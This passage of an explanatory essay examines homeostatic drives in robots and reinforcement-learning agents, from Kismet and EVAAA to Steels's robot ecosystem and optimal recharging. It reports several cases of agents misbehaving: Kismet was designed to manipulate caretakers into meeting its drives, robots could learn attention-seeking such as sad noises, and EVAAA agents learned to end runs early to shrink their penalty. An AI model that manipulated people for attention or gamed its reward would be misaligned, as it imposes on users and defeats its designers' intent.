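Liu and colleagues found that the mice detected company mainly by touch. They separated some mice from their sisters with a perforated divider, which let them hear and smell each other but not touch. After three days, these mice responded to a reunion about as strongly as mice that had been completely alone.

Soft cloth could also provide the touch. In a strain that is especially sensitive to isolation, mice that ran 30 times through a cloth-lined tunnel interacted less at their next reunion. An unlined tunnel made no difference. Running through a cloth tunnel also inhibited more than 90 per cent of the recorded isolation neurons.

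Kismet was just as easy to satisfy with a substitute. Its face detector compared the brightness of regions in a small patch of the image, because eyes, for example, are usually darker than the skin around them. A plush toy cow passed this test. When an experimenter moved the cow gently in front of Kismet, the robot looked interested and happy, and when she showed it the cow's back, it became lonely.

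The detector also missed real people. In a test on photographs, it found only 34 of 48 faces. Nine of the 14 misses came from three people it never detected, one of whom had a full beard and another dark-rimmed glasses. Breazeal and Scassellati point out that it worked much better on live people, who move and usually try to be seen. Still, it might have missed a bearded visitor and left Kismet's social drive unsatisfied, even though a toy cow would have satisfied it.

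Maggie's measure was closer to what its designers cared about, because it distinguished kind from unkind treatment. But a compliment counted whether or not the speaker meant it.

A battery gauge can be wrong too, but someone is likely to notice, because a robot whose gauge reads full when the battery is almost empty soon stops. If a loneliness counter reads zero because the robot is looking at a toy cow, the robot carries on as normal. It has no loneliness apart from the counter, so the counter can be wrong only about what the designer meant it to measure.

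### Unwanted attention-seeking

A robot that regulates the number of faces in view has a reason to attract people, whether or not they want to be there. Breazeal and Scassellati wanted Kismet to learn "how to manipulate the caretaker into satisfying its internal drives". This makes sense in a laboratory where the caretaker has come to teach the robot, but a user at home might be working or tired of the robot.

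Maggie's way of finding company was unobtrusive, but it learned to keep still only because that worked on the people in its laboratory. The same algorithm could have learned to follow people around or make sad noises if those actions had been available and had worked better. The reward included no penalty for taking up someone's time.

Kismet's upper limit on stimulation protected the robot, but not the user, from too much attention. A satiable drive does more for the user, because the robot stops seeking conversation once it has had enough.

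How soon the robot seeks contact again depends on the decay rate the designer chose. Kismet looked sad within 35 seconds of losing sight of a face, and a household robot with the same decay rate would seek attention all day. If the variable took days to decay, the robot would be easier to live with, but it would also have less drive to be sociable, and a designer would add the variable to provide that drive.

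### Adding another agent's needs to the drive

A designer can make a robot regulate another agent's condition alongside its own, instead of making it regulate contact. Yoshida and Man tested this in simulation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and extended the work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They based their first environment on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

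One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each has either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it eats. The Possessor can eat, which guarantees that its own energy will be high, or pass food to the Partner. The run ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

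Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

- One regulated only its own energy and could not see the Partner's.
- One could see the Partner's energy but still regulated only its own.
- One could not see the Partner's energy, but its drive included the Partner's drive.
- One had both the information and the coupling.

For the two coupled versions, the drive was

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

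The two uncoupled Possessors rarely passed food, and their runs stayed short throughout training. Both coupled Possessors learned to keep themselves and the Partner fed. The one that couldn't see the Partner's energy passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it, while the one that could see it learned to pass food mainly when the Partner's energy was low.

Seeing the Partner's energy was not enough to make the Possessor share food, because it gave the Possessor more information without changing its reward. An agent's drive is about 3.00 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If the Possessor passes food instead of eating it, it takes a 10 per cent risk of its own energy becoming low, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. It gets nothing in return unless the two agents' drives are coupled, in which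 case feeding the Partner lowers the Partner's drive by 2.94 and the Possessor's by half of that, or 1.47.

An uncoupled Possessor has no reason to help the Partner, even though the run ends for both agents if the Partner starves. The Possessor's reward depends only on changes in its drive, so it loses nothing if the run ends while its own energy is high.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger environments. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to reach the Partner. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and an agent that ran low on energy or had a random accident could not move until the other fed it. The uncoupled agents did not learn to help even in the field, where an agent might benefit from keeping a potential rescuer alive.

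In the 2025 experiments, the Possessor also had to work out the Partner's energy from its "expression", a set of five numbers. Both agents produced expressions in the same way. The Possessor learned how its own expressions corresponded to its energy, then used that knowledge to interpret the Partner's expressions.

In the five-position environment, runs without coupling lasted about 350 steps. An unfed Partner would survive about that long, since an agent that starts at its setpoint runs out of energy after 333 steps. With coupling and a trained decoder, runs averaged 2,147 steps, or between 2,625 and 2,812 if the Possessor also received the Partner's expression or decoded energy as an input. Unexpectedly, coupling through an untrained decoder also raised the average, to between 1,125 and 1,628 steps.

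The coupling must also be strong enough to change what the agent does. In the first environment, an agent looking one step ahead should feed a hungry Partner whenever the coupling weight is above 0.1. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, used a different controller in a similar game, in which the agent switched from eating to passing at a coupling of about 0.91. The two scales may not be comparable, but in both games an agent with coupling just below the threshold behaves as selfishly as one with none. Sanyal also found that coupling did not guarantee a rescue when the agents used energy faster.

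### Could vulnerable robots acquire empathy?

In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argued in *Science Robotics* that AI needs empathy to keep it from making harmful and irreversible decisions. They criticised existing work for teaching machines to recognise emotions and perform suitable responses, because a human sociopath can do both without caring about anyone. They proposed building machines that are vulnerable themselves and also affected by what happens to others. In Crable's article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Damasio says an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

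Yoshida and Man's experiments support only part of this proposal. All their agents were vulnerable to starvation, but the uncoupled ones still let their partners starve, so vulnerability was not enough to make them help. The coupled agents learned to read their partners' needs, but their concern for those needs was built into the drive, not learned. Yoshida and Man conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond an agent's own homeostasis.

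A robot would also have more trouble reading a person than these agents had reading each other. The Possessor could use its own expressions as a guide because the Partner's worked exactly the same way. A robot could learn very little from its own low battery about what a tired person looks like. Even a robot that reads one person perfectly may ignore harm to everyone else.

Vulnerability also gives the robot needs that compete with people's. If the Partner's need has a weight of 0.5, a Possessor that is low on energy will eat before it feeds an equally hungry Partner, because eating reduces its drive by 2.94 and passing the food reduces it by only 1.47. A designer could raise the weight above 1, but then the reason for giving the robot its own needs is less clear.

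In seven responses to the survey reported in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, or 8.3 per cent of those analysed, people favoured a robot that understands people's feelings but has none of its own. There is also an ethical objection to giving machines feelings. *Artificial consciousness* describes a call for a moratorium until 2050 on research into artificial consciousness, because a conscious machine might suffer. This objection is more serious if the aim is to build machines that really feel than it is for a food-sharing simulation, where a number is no reason to think that anything is suffering.

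A designer who only wants a robot to help people could reward it for helping. Yoshida and Man's coupling does this. It adds the two drives together, so the Possessor's reward is the fall in its own drive plus half the fall in the Partner's. The second part is a reward for feeding the Partner.

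## Does choosing the variables amount to specifying the task?

If Yoshida and Man had wanted their Possessor to do something other than feed its partner, they could have added a different variable to its drive. So it is unclear whether a homeostatic agent works without a task, or whether its designer specifies the task by choosing the variables.

### Two views

Yoshida and colleagues argue in their 2025 review that a homeostatic agent can learn to meet several needs "without relying on an externally defined reward system outside the agent's body". Lee et al. (2025) make a similar claim in *EVAAA* about agents in their simulated world. They write that because the reward comes from an agent's internal state, the agent can form its own goals "without manually engineered, task-specific reward functions". *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*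 (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) contrasts such agents with conventional ones, which rely on their designers for new goals.

This approach could save a designer a lot of work. A designer might otherwise write separate rewards for finding food in an open field, in a maze, and at night with a predator nearby. A single formula for hunger covers all three, and it also makes the agent stop eating when it has had enough. Animals seem to work this way. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) argues that a small set of wants keeps control over a brain's much larger cognitive system, and that AI safety researchers should learn from this.

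The opposing view is that a designer who gives an agent hunger has decided that it should look for food. On this view, the designer still specifies the task, but by choosing the variables instead of writing a reward formula.

Part of the disagreement is about what "externally defined" means. A robot can compute its reward inside its body from its battery gauge, and in that sense the reward is internal, but the designer still decided that the reward should depend on the battery. Lee, Oh and colleagues themselves quote Singh and colleagues' remark that "all rewards are internal". If that is right, computing its reward internally does not distinguish a homeostatic agent from any other.

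### Any task can become a drive

Suppose a designer wants a robot to collect dirt, and would normally give it one point of reward per unit. The designer can instead give it a regulated variable, $x$, that goes up by one for every unit collected. This is a *task variable*, which records progress on the designer's task and doesn't affect the robot's survival.

Write $R_t$ for the ordinary task reward at step $t$, and $x^*$ for a setpoint too high for the robot to reach. Then

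$$x_{t+1} = x_t + R_t, \qquad D_t = x^* - x_t$$

and the drive reduction is

$$D_t - D_{t+1} = x_{t+1} - x_t = R_t$$

For example, let the setpoint be 100 and the variable start at 10. The robot collects 3 units of dirt, so the variable rises to 13, the drive falls from 90 to 87, and the reward is 3. If it then spills 5 units, the variable falls to 8, the drive rises to 92, and the reward is −5. The robot would have received the same rewards without the setpoint and drive.

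The same steps work for chess points, advertising clicks or any other finite reward that a program can calculate. So calling an agent "homeostatic" doesn't rule out any task until someone restricts which variables it may regulate.

The setpoint does have to be high enough that the robot can't exceed it. With a setpoint of 100, a robot starting at 10 would begin to lose reward for cleaning once it had collected 90 more units. If a run lasts at most 1,000 steps and the robot can collect at most 3 units per step, a setpoint of 3,010 is high enough.

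For a run that never ends, no finite setpoint is high enough, but the problem can be solved by regulating the amount of dirt collected in the latest step, $R_t$, with a setpoint of 3, the most the robot can collect in one step. The drive after each step is then $3 - R_t$. Minimising the discounted sum of these drives means maximising the discounted sum of $R_t$, so the robot should behave exactly as it would if it earned a point per unit of dirt. The drive also resembles a bodily need, because it falls to zero when the robot works at full speed and rises when it stops.

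Combining a task variable with real needs takes care because the rewards depend on how the drive is calculated. If the drive is the sum of the deviations, the task reward is added to the reward for charging. With the Euclidean drive, a large deviation in one variable greatly reduces the reward for correcting smaller deviations in the others. Suppose the robot is 3,000 units short of its dirt setpoint and 30 units short of a full charge. A full recharge lowers the drive from about 3,000.15 to 3,000, so the reward is 0.15, compared with 30 under the sum, and the robot has almost no incentive to charge.

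### The link to reward shaping

An older result about rewards supports the same conclusion. Designers often add a bonus to speed up learning, such as a point for every step towards a charging dock. A badly designed bonus can change which behaviour earns the most reward. If steps away from the dock lose no points, the robot can earn points forever by walking back and forth.

Adding a bonus to guide learning is called *reward shaping*. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state any number, called its potential. The bonus for a step is the new state's potential, multiplied by the discount factor $g$, minus the old state's potential.

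Now let the potential be minus the drive, so that states near the setpoint have high potential. Write $D$ for the drive before a step and $D'$ for the drive after it. The safe bonus is then $D - gD'$, which is almost the same as drive reduction:

$$D - D' = (D - gD') - (1-g)D'$$

In the dirt example, with $g = 0.9$, the shaping term is 90 − 78.3 = 11.7. Subtracting the other term, 0.1 × 87 = 8.7, leaves the reward of 3.

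By the theorem, the shaping term cannot affect which policy is best. That depends only on the second term, a penalty proportional to the drive after each step. Rewarding the agent for *reducing* its drive may therefore help it learn, but what it should learn depends entirely on $D$, which is defined by the variables, their setpoints and the function that combines them.

The theorem is consistent with the 2021 comparison by Yoshida et al., in which the difference in drive outperformed other homeostatic rewards, because the theorem is about the best possible policy, and an algorithm may find that policy faster with one reward than with another. But a better reward formula can't make up for a badly chosen list of variables.

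### Which variables should be allowed?

Lee and colleagues list three properties of an internal state. First, it has its own dynamics, and the outside world affects it only through a boundary, as the weather affects body temperature through the skin. Second, it is more stable than the outside world. Third, it is the source of the agent's reward. The dirt counter arguably has all three, because the room affects it only through the dirt sensor, it changes only when the robot collects or spills something, and the reward comes from it.

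A stricter rule would allow only drives that can reach zero. This would exclude the counter with the unreachable setpoint, but not the variable that tracks the latest step, since its drive reaches zero at 3 units.

The strictest option would be to allow only essential variables. This would exclude dirt, because a robot does not break down when the floor is dirty. It would also exclude Kismet's social drive and the image brightness of the Las Palmas robot.

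In software, though, the designer decides what counts as survival. The Nao "died" of thirst only because Lewis and Cañamero had written that rule. A similar rule could end the run whenever a robot's dirt count fell too low, which would make the dirt count an essential variable. The restriction to essential variables is meaningful only for physical conditions, such as an empty battery or a burnt-out motor, that stop the machine whether or not the program has a rule about them.

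Few people who work on homeostatic agents want a restriction that strict. Yoshida and colleagues discuss a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people's financial goals act as setpoints. Lee and colleagues suggest that their framework could apply to transportation, manufacturing and financial modelling. A program that keeps a bank balance near a target could be useful, but the target would be a task somebody had chosen.

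### A robot with a purpose among its needs

Some designers deliberately include the task among the agent's needs. In *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020) start from the problem that a robot may have to work in places its designer has never seen. The designer can't tell it to use a particular wall socket, because the next building might not have one. But the robot needs charge everywhere, and it can learn how to meet that need in each place.

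One framework divides a robot's operational needs into four kinds. Three concern survival: energy, maintenance (such as a service after a certain number of operating hours) and integrity, which a robot might measure through abnormal motor currents. The fourth is "purpose dependent" and covers whatever else the designer wants the robot to do. In this framework, the designer can control the robot's purpose only by defining its needs and their drives.

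Romero and colleagues also include "cognitive" drives that encourage learning. One is novelty, which sends the robot towards unfamiliar situations. Another is effectance, which makes it repeat an action that had an unexpected effect until it can predict and reproduce that effect.

Romero and colleagues first tested these two cognitive drives alone on Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. While exploring, the robot bumped into an orange block and moved it. It had not predicted this, so it practised until it could push the block reliably, and then its motivation to do so faded. Later, an object ended up between its gripper pads and triggered a built-in reflex to close them, and the robot learned to grasp through the same kind of practice. The researchers had not specified either skill, but they had chosen the objects on the table and supplied the reflex.

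In the second experiment, the robot was to assemble blocks, put them in a storage area and satisfy any people who came by. It started with six skills, including grasping, pushing and asking for help, and already knew which goals would reduce which drives. It had three operational drives:

- The task drive was $1 - (\text{assembled} \times \text{in storage})$, where each term is 1 if true and 0 if false. It fell to zero when an assembled piece reached storage. The program then reset both terms to zero, so the robot had a reason to build another.
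- The human drive counted only when someone was present, and fell when that person gave a thumbs-up. One operator wanted to see each finished piece, and another wanted a full basket.
- The "energy" drive measured the light in the room. The Baxter relied on cameras, so it needed light to work, but this drive had nothing to do with its electricity supply.

The task drive is satiable, so a rule that allowed only satiable drives would not have excluded it.

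The robot multiplied its drives by 0.85 for the task, 0.95 for people and 1.0 for light, then pursued the available goal with the strongest weighted drive. Romero and colleagues chose these weights after trying seven combinations in four scenarios, each for 400 time steps. When the task outweighed people, the robot ignored the operators and showed them nothing. When the task outweighed light, the room became too dark and the robot stopped after two pieces. When both people and light outweighed the task, the robot behaved as the researchers wanted. Only the order of the weights mattered, not their exact values.

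So a designer could swap two numbers and turn a robot that ignored people into one that served them. Romero and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it lets designers easily give the same robot different purposes. It is also good evidence that the drives and their weights specify the robot's purpose.

Specifying needs instead of actions saved some work. The robot assembled pieces until the light faded, turned on a lamp with a button, and went back to work. It once interrupted a demonstration to turn on the lamp while an operator waited. When the experimenters removed the button, the robot asked a person for help, using a link it already had between people and light. When it ran out of blocks, it had no known way to reduce its task drive, so the novelty drive took over and it tried one skill after another. Eventually it asked for help, and someone brought more blocks. The robot then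 added this solution to its stored links between drives and goals, which nobody had programmed it to do.

### EVAAA: survival as the only reward

EVAAA (Essential Variables in Autonomous and Adaptive Agents) has no purpose-dependent drive, so it is a better test of the claim that an agent needs no task. Its agents live in a three-dimensional simulated world and regulate four variables: satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage. The reward is how much the variables' deviation from their setpoints falls, and a run ends if any variable leaves its viable range.

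An agent can move forward, turn left or right, eat, or do nothing. It sees a small colour image and also senses smells, heat, collisions and its own four variables. Training has four levels:

1. The agent looks for resources in open fields.
2. Obstacles such as bonfires and rocks appear, along with landmarks that show where resources are.
3. Walls divide up the terrain, and in the harder version food appears in only one randomly chosen region.
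4. A predator patrols, and day and night change the temperature, the visibility and the predator's activity.

The researchers then tested the agents in seven environments they had not seen in training. One offered a choice between two resources when the agent needed one more than the other. Others included a Y-shaped maze, a resource the agent could reach only by risking damage, and a sudden change in the agent's internal state that should have made it switch goals. All seven used the same reward formula.

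DQN and PPO, two widely used learning algorithms that do not plan ahead with a model of the world, managed to survive only in the easiest version of the first level. DreamerV3, which learns such a model, survived longest at every level, but its performance dropped sharply at the hardest ones. All three algorithms did better on complex levels if they had worked up through the easier ones. Eight human volunteers scored close to perfect on every test, much better than any of the agents. Training DreamerV3 on harder levels did not consistently improve its test results, so the reward carried over to new environments more reliably than the skills did.

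Some useful behaviour appeared without a specific reward for it. In the test with two resources, agents that had trained beyond the easiest version sometimes set off towards the wrong resource, then corrected themselves and took a detour to the one they needed.

Some agents trained in the level where food appeared in one random region learned to end a run when they couldn't find food. They repeated this unwanted behaviour in the Y-maze. This can happen when an agent is penalised for every step away from its setpoints but gets no extra penalty for dying, because a quick death then brings a smaller total penalty than slow starvation. The designer therefore also has to decide whether to penalise death.

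### What did EVAAA's designers specify?

| Part of the design | What the designers decided |
|---|---|
| Variables | Which four to include, and how each changes over time |
| Reward | Four setpoints, and how much deviation to allow in each variable |
| Survival | The viable range of each variable |
| Resources | What restores each variable, by how much, and where to find it |
| Hazards | Obstacles, temperature, the cycle of day and night, and how the predator rests, searches, chases and attacks |
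| Agent | Five actions and five kinds of sensing |
| Training | Four levels and their order |
| Tests | Seven environments, and what counts as success in each |

Not all of this should count as specifying a task, because anyone who trains an agent in a simulation has to build a world and give the agent senses and actions. The extra work in a homeostatic design is mostly in the first three rows. Each variable needs at least a setpoint, an allowed deviation and a rate of change, even if the viable range follows from the allowed deviation, so four variables need at least twelve numbers. The designers also have to decide how much each resource restores.

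In return, they did not have to write separate rewards for the seven tests, and an eighth test would not need one either.

However, the designers did specify what they wanted in each test, by counting a run as a success if the agent obtained a resource within a set number of steps or survived to the end. These criteria matched the agent's reward because the designers had built the tests around food, water, warmth and danger. Hunger gives an agent a reason to search a maze that contains food, but it would have helped the agent find a red key only if the designers had put food where the key was.

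In *Avalon*, an earlier survival benchmark by Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, agents have to survive in many simulated worlds by crossing terrain, finding food and avoiding hazards. The designers explicitly keep the reward the same from task to task and create new tasks by changing the world.

### How a survival game taught a network to recognise digits

An agent that learns to survive can also learn abilities that seem unrelated to survival. Cho, Lee and Yoon (2021), in *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification*, trained a neural network to play a simple survival game. At each step the agent met a predator, prey, rotten food or nothing, and could stay, run or eat. It saw a handwritten digit for each encounter and never received a label for what it had met. Each kind of encounter had two digits. In one version, 6 and 7 meant a predator, 2 and 3 meant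 prey, 4 and 5 meant rotten food, and 0 and 1 meant nothing.

The agent had two internal variables, hunger and sickness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned their values at the start of a game but had to keep track of them after that. Staying put added 0.05 to hunger and took 0.05 off sickness, while running added 0.15 to hunger and 0.10 to sickness. Eating prey reset hunger to zero and added 0.05 to sickness. The agent could die if either variable rose above 0.7, and was certain to die if either reached 1.0. A predator had a 60 per cent chance of killing the agent if it stayed put and a 70 per cent chance if it tried to eat.

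The agent received one point for every step it stayed alive. It was not strictly homeostatic, because its reward was not based on drive reduction and it faced threats other than hunger and sickness. But the study shows what an agent can learn when its only goal is to survive.

After training, Cho and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the four numbers that the image-processing part of the network produced for each image. The classifier identified the kind of encounter in 93.57 per cent of test images on average. The network had grouped digits by what they meant for survival rather than what they looked like. A second part of the network had learned to track the internal variables, with correlations of 0.98 for hunger and 0.95 for sickness.

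Knowing its internal state also helped the agent learn to classify images. Another version, which had no information about hunger or sickness, classified images with only 75.6 per cent accuracy. It survived for fewer than 20 steps on average, compared with about 40 for an agent that could read both variables directly.

Cho and colleagues built a game in which classifying images helped the agent, though they never explicitly required it to. In their tables of rules, prey and rotten food differ only in how much eating them adds to sickness, which is 0.05 for prey and 0.25 for rotten food. If both values were 0.05, the agent would have no reason to distinguish a 2 from a 4, even though its variables and reward would be exactly the same. The designers gave it that reason through the rules for food, without writing "separate these images" into the reward.

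They also point out that a network without a specified task could easily develop unexpected or unwanted functions. They advise extra caution when using such functions for anything related to safety or privacy.

### How much work does this save?

A short list of variables can save a designer from specifying many intermediate goals. Romero and colleagues didn't have to tell the Baxter robot when to turn on the lamp, and EVAAA's designers didn't have to tell the agent when to switch from looking for food to looking for water.

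Some of this saving comes from reinforcement learning in general. A chess program rewarded only for winning learns openings, traps and endgames that nobody specified. Similarly, a Baxter rewarded only for finished pieces could in principle learn to turn on the lamp, because it can't assemble anything in the dark. A separate drive for light makes the problem easier, since the robot doesn't have to discover how darkness affects its output.

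The more distinctive advantage of satiable drives is that the designer doesn't have to write rules for switching between needs, such as when to stop eating and start drinking. The timing adjusts to the agent's condition. The designer still has to decide how much each need matters, as Romero and colleagues did when they ranked people above assembly.

A designer also has to make sure that satisfying the variables produces the behaviour people want. This is easiest in a simulation, where the designer controls the food, the hazards and the rules of survival as well as the variables. In animals, natural selection produced a similar match between their wants and their environment.

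In a kitchen that nobody arranged around its needs, a robot that regulates only its battery and motor temperature has reasons to find a socket and to rest when it overheats, but none to wash the dishes. AlphaGalileo describes a planetary rover that suspends an operation when its battery or temperature becomes unsafe, because it has to stay in working order to complete its mission. The rover's needs and mission don't conflict in this case, but its needs don't determine which rocks it should study.

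The kitchen robot's designer could specify the task openly by adding a task variable for clean dishes. Alternatively, the designer could let the robot recharge only after it has washed some dishes. The list of variables would then contain only the robot's own needs, but the rule for supplying electricity would specify the task.

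## Does an agent that keeps its battery charged do useful work?

Suppose a designer applies the strictest restriction and lets a robot regulate only its battery charge. Once the robot has found a charger, it has no reason to leave, because its drive is zero while it sits there with a full battery. If it leaves to wash dishes, uses 20 units of charge and later regains them, it loses 20 units of reward and then earns 20. The gain comes later, so with discounting the trip is a net loss.

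### The fungus eater

In the early 1960s, the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot that collects uranium ore on a distant planet. It feeds on a fungus that grows there, and it dies if its store runs out. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, explains that Toda gave ore a value of its own, while fungus was valuable only because it let the robot collect more ore. A robot that regulated only its food would not collect ore.

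Toda's robot also had no reason to hurry, because ore collected tomorrow was worth as much as ore collected today. In 1994 Rolf Pfeifer added an owner who would dismiss the robot if it collected ore too slowly. As Wawerla points out, this works only if unemployment is bad by the robot's own values. Pfeifer's simulated fungus eater compared its energy level with its rate of ore collection. It looked for ore when the energy level was higher and for fungus otherwise, so its designer had in effect given it a task variable.

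Pfeifer and Scheier, in *Embodied Cognitive Science*, distinguish an agent's task from its behaviour. A robot mower's task is to keep the grass short, and mowing is the behaviour that achieves it. Animals have no tasks in this sense. An animal can bring food to the nest without any internal representation of that as its task, even if an observer describes it that way. If the same is true of robots, a robot that regulates only its charge could still do useful work, provided its behaviour happens to have the right effect.

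Pfeifer and Scheier also describe a robot that collects soda cans but spends so long at its charger that more cans pile up than it can ever clear. If 10 cans appear every hour and the robot can collect 30 an hour, it needs to work 8 hours a day. If it spends 17 hours a day at the charger, it collects only 210 of the day's 240 cans, and the backlog grows by 30 a day. Such a robot has plenty of charge and is surviving by Ashby's definition, but Pfeifer and Scheier conclude that it is not self-sufficient, because their definition treats the job as one of its needs.

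### Work, find fuel, refuel

The Oxford zoologist David McFarland studied robots much as he studied animals. He and Bösser argued in 1993 that an owner invests in a robot only for the task it does. *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (McFarland and Spier, 1997) describes a working robot's life as a repeated cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling.

Wawerla reports tracking both the robot's energy and the money it earned for its owner. Suppose a robot starts with 100 units of energy and no money. It uses 40 units of energy to earn 30 units of money, then another 20 to find a charger. If a full recharge costs 25 units of money, the robot finishes the cycle with 100 units of energy and a profit of 5. If a full recharge costs 35, the robot can afford only part of one, so it starts each cycle with less energy than the last and eventually runs out.

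Like Lewis and Cañamero's Nao, the robot combined each deficit with a sensory cue, but it simply multiplied the two. When no charger was in view, the energy cue was zero, so the robot would keep working however low its battery got. McFarland and Spier therefore added a small constant cue to represent the robot's trust that there was a charger somewhere.

The robot had a work deficit as well as an energy deficit, so it was regulating more than survival variables. A robot regulating only its charge has no reason to travel from the charger back to work, a step that Wawerla points out is missing from the cycle.

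McFarland's *The point of view of a zoologist* compares the "selective pressures (or market forces)" that shape successive versions of an animal or a machine. Customers are part of a robot's ecological niche, and they would soon stop buying a robot that never left its charger, just as natural selection would eliminate an animal that never looked for food. But the market acts on designs, and an owner's disappointment doesn't lower the battery charge of a robot already sold. The manufacturer still has to find a way to make the next model do useful work.

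### The Brussels robot ecosystem

McFarland and Luc Steels, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, found a way to make robots work for their electricity. *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* (Steels, 1994) describes small Lego robots in an arena with a charging station and several boxes containing lamps. The lamps and the station shared a constant supply of electricity, so fully lit lamps left too little for the robots. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking against its box, but the lamp slowly brightened again. Constructor University's *The Basic Ecosystem* calls the lamps "a kind of working task which is paid in energy".

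The robots dimmed the lamps without having a routine for it. Blue light from the station attracted a robot more strongly as its battery ran down, while yellow light from the lamps attracted it when it needed charge and the station had little available. The robot drove towards a lamp, hit the box, backed away because its touch sensors registered an obstacle, and was drawn in again. This continued until the lamp was too dim to attract it.

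A similar mechanism stopped the robots from staying on the charger. The charging current held a robot still, but this current fell as the battery filled, and the robot's default forward movement then carried it away. So here too, the robots left because of a rule their builders had written.

The builders could also set how much work the robots had to do by changing how much power the lamps used and how fast the lamps recovered. In a later article for Cabinet magazine, Steels writes that they made the environment too demanding for one robot to survive alone. While one robot charged, the other had to push the boxes. When the second robot ran low, it pushed the first off the station and took its place. In the 1994 paper, however, Steels reported that the system worked with one robot as well as with two.

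### What the robots learned

In the experiments that Steels describes in Cabinet, each robot adjusted how hard it worked based on how much energy it found available while recharging. If there was too little, it worked harder next time, and if there was plenty left over, it worked a bit less. Two identical robots came to share the time at work and at the charger roughly equally.

Then one robot began to work much less and roamed around the arena, while the other pushed the boxes for twice as long and was close to collapse. Steels traced this to a feedback loop. If robot A happened to be less effective at pushing, robot B found less energy at the station and worked harder. Robot A then found more energy and worked even less. A robot's charge was therefore a poor guide to how much work it had done.

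Steels also gave a simulated robot a harder problem, which Wawerla describes. The robot already had a few basic behaviours, such as moving forward and lining up with the charger or a lamp, but had to learn when to use them. It tried random links between its sensors and these behaviours, and recorded its highest and lowest energy levels during each trial. It kept a link if the midpoint between the two levels was higher than before. For example, if its energy had ranged from 40 to 80 and now ranged from 50 to 90, the midpoint rose from 60 to 70, so the robot kept the new link.

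This learning rule did not include lamps or work, so a robot could learn to seek out the lamps only because dimming them left more electricity for the charger. If the builders had put the lamps on a separate circuit, the same rule would have given the robot no reason to touch them.

Andreas Birk, who also worked on the ecosystem, argued that Steels's rule was too slow for emergencies. He added a faster signal that penalized rises in power consumption and rewarded falls. This would teach a robot to stop pushing against a wall, for instance. But pushing a lamp's box presumably uses extra power too, so the faster signal could discourage the work that Steels's rule rewards. Wawerla notes that Birk gave no figures for how well the combination performed.

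Rewarding a robot with energy has another drawback. Hunger is a satiable drive, so a larger reward can lead the robot to do less work. Suppose a kitchen robot uses 60 units of energy a day to stay on, and one more for each dish it washes. If its owner gives it 4 units per dish, it gains 3 units from each and has to wash 20 dishes a day. If the owner gives it 7, it gains 6 units from each and can stop after 10.

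### Patient and impatient owners

A robot that runs for longer may do more work, but it uses time and energy to keep itself running. In *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, Wawerla and Vaughan (2008) calculated when recharging is worthwhile. Their robot travels between a charger and a work site. It earns reward only while working, and the reward shrinks with time because owners usually want a job done soon. With a discount factor of $g$ per second, a second of work done $t$ seconds from now is worth $g^t$.

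If the robot starts work at time $a$ and continues for $w$ seconds, it earns

$$R_0 = \int_a^{a+w} g^t\,dt = g^a\,\frac{1-g^w}{-\ln g}$$

Wawerla and Vaughan show that a robot should either stop work with just enough charge to get back to the charger, or keep working until its battery is empty. Stopping any earlier only delays valuable work. If it refuels for ever and each full cycle takes $T$ seconds, every work period is worth $g^T$ times as much as the one before, so the total is

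$$R_{\text{forever}} = R_0 + g^T R_0 + g^{2T} R_0 + \dots = \frac{R_0}{1-g^T}$$

If the robot instead spends the energy for its return trip on $b$ more seconds of work, it earns

$$R_{\text{once}} = R_0 + \int_{a+w}^{a+w+b} g^t\,dt$$

and is then stranded.

In the simulations, the trip between the charger and the work site took about 85 seconds each way. Working used energy twice as fast as driving did, and twice as fast as charging restored it. If the robot starts with an empty battery and charges for 300 seconds, it stores enough energy for 150 seconds of work. Driving there and back uses as much energy as 85 seconds of work, so the robot can work for only 65 seconds of a 535-second cycle. If it doesn't return to the charger, it can work for another 42.5 seconds.

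For a patient owner with $g = 0.999$, work delayed by about eleven and a half minutes is worth half as much. The first work period is worth 42.8 and each later one is worth 59 per cent of the one before, so an agent that refuels for ever does work worth 103 in total. If it instead spends its last charge on the job, it adds 26.5 to the first period, for a total of 69.

For an impatient owner with $g = 0.99$, work loses half its value in 69 seconds. The first work period is worth 0.996, and the next is worth less than 0.5% of that. Refuelling for ever therefore earns a total of 1.00, while the extra 42.5 seconds of work bring the total to 1.37.

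| Plan | Robot's lifespan | Reward for patient owner | Reward for impatient owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the charger | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| Work and refuel for ever | Unlimited | 103 | 1.00 |
| Spend the last charge on the job | About 8 minutes | 69 | 1.37 |

When Wawerla and Vaughan let the robot choose the best charging time for each discount factor, the better plan changed at $g = 0.9979$. At that discount factor, work loses half its value in five and a half minutes. Their simulation of a robot in an office with one charger and one work site closely matched this prediction.

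Wawerla and Vaughan conclude that a robot's owner is "indifferent to the lifespan of the robot", and they call this a key difference between robots and animals. In their model, a longer life is useful only if it brings more discounted work. They suggest that a robot on a rescue mission might do better to use up its battery on the job. But their reward leaves out the cost of the robot, and an owner who has to buy another one will care about its lifespan.

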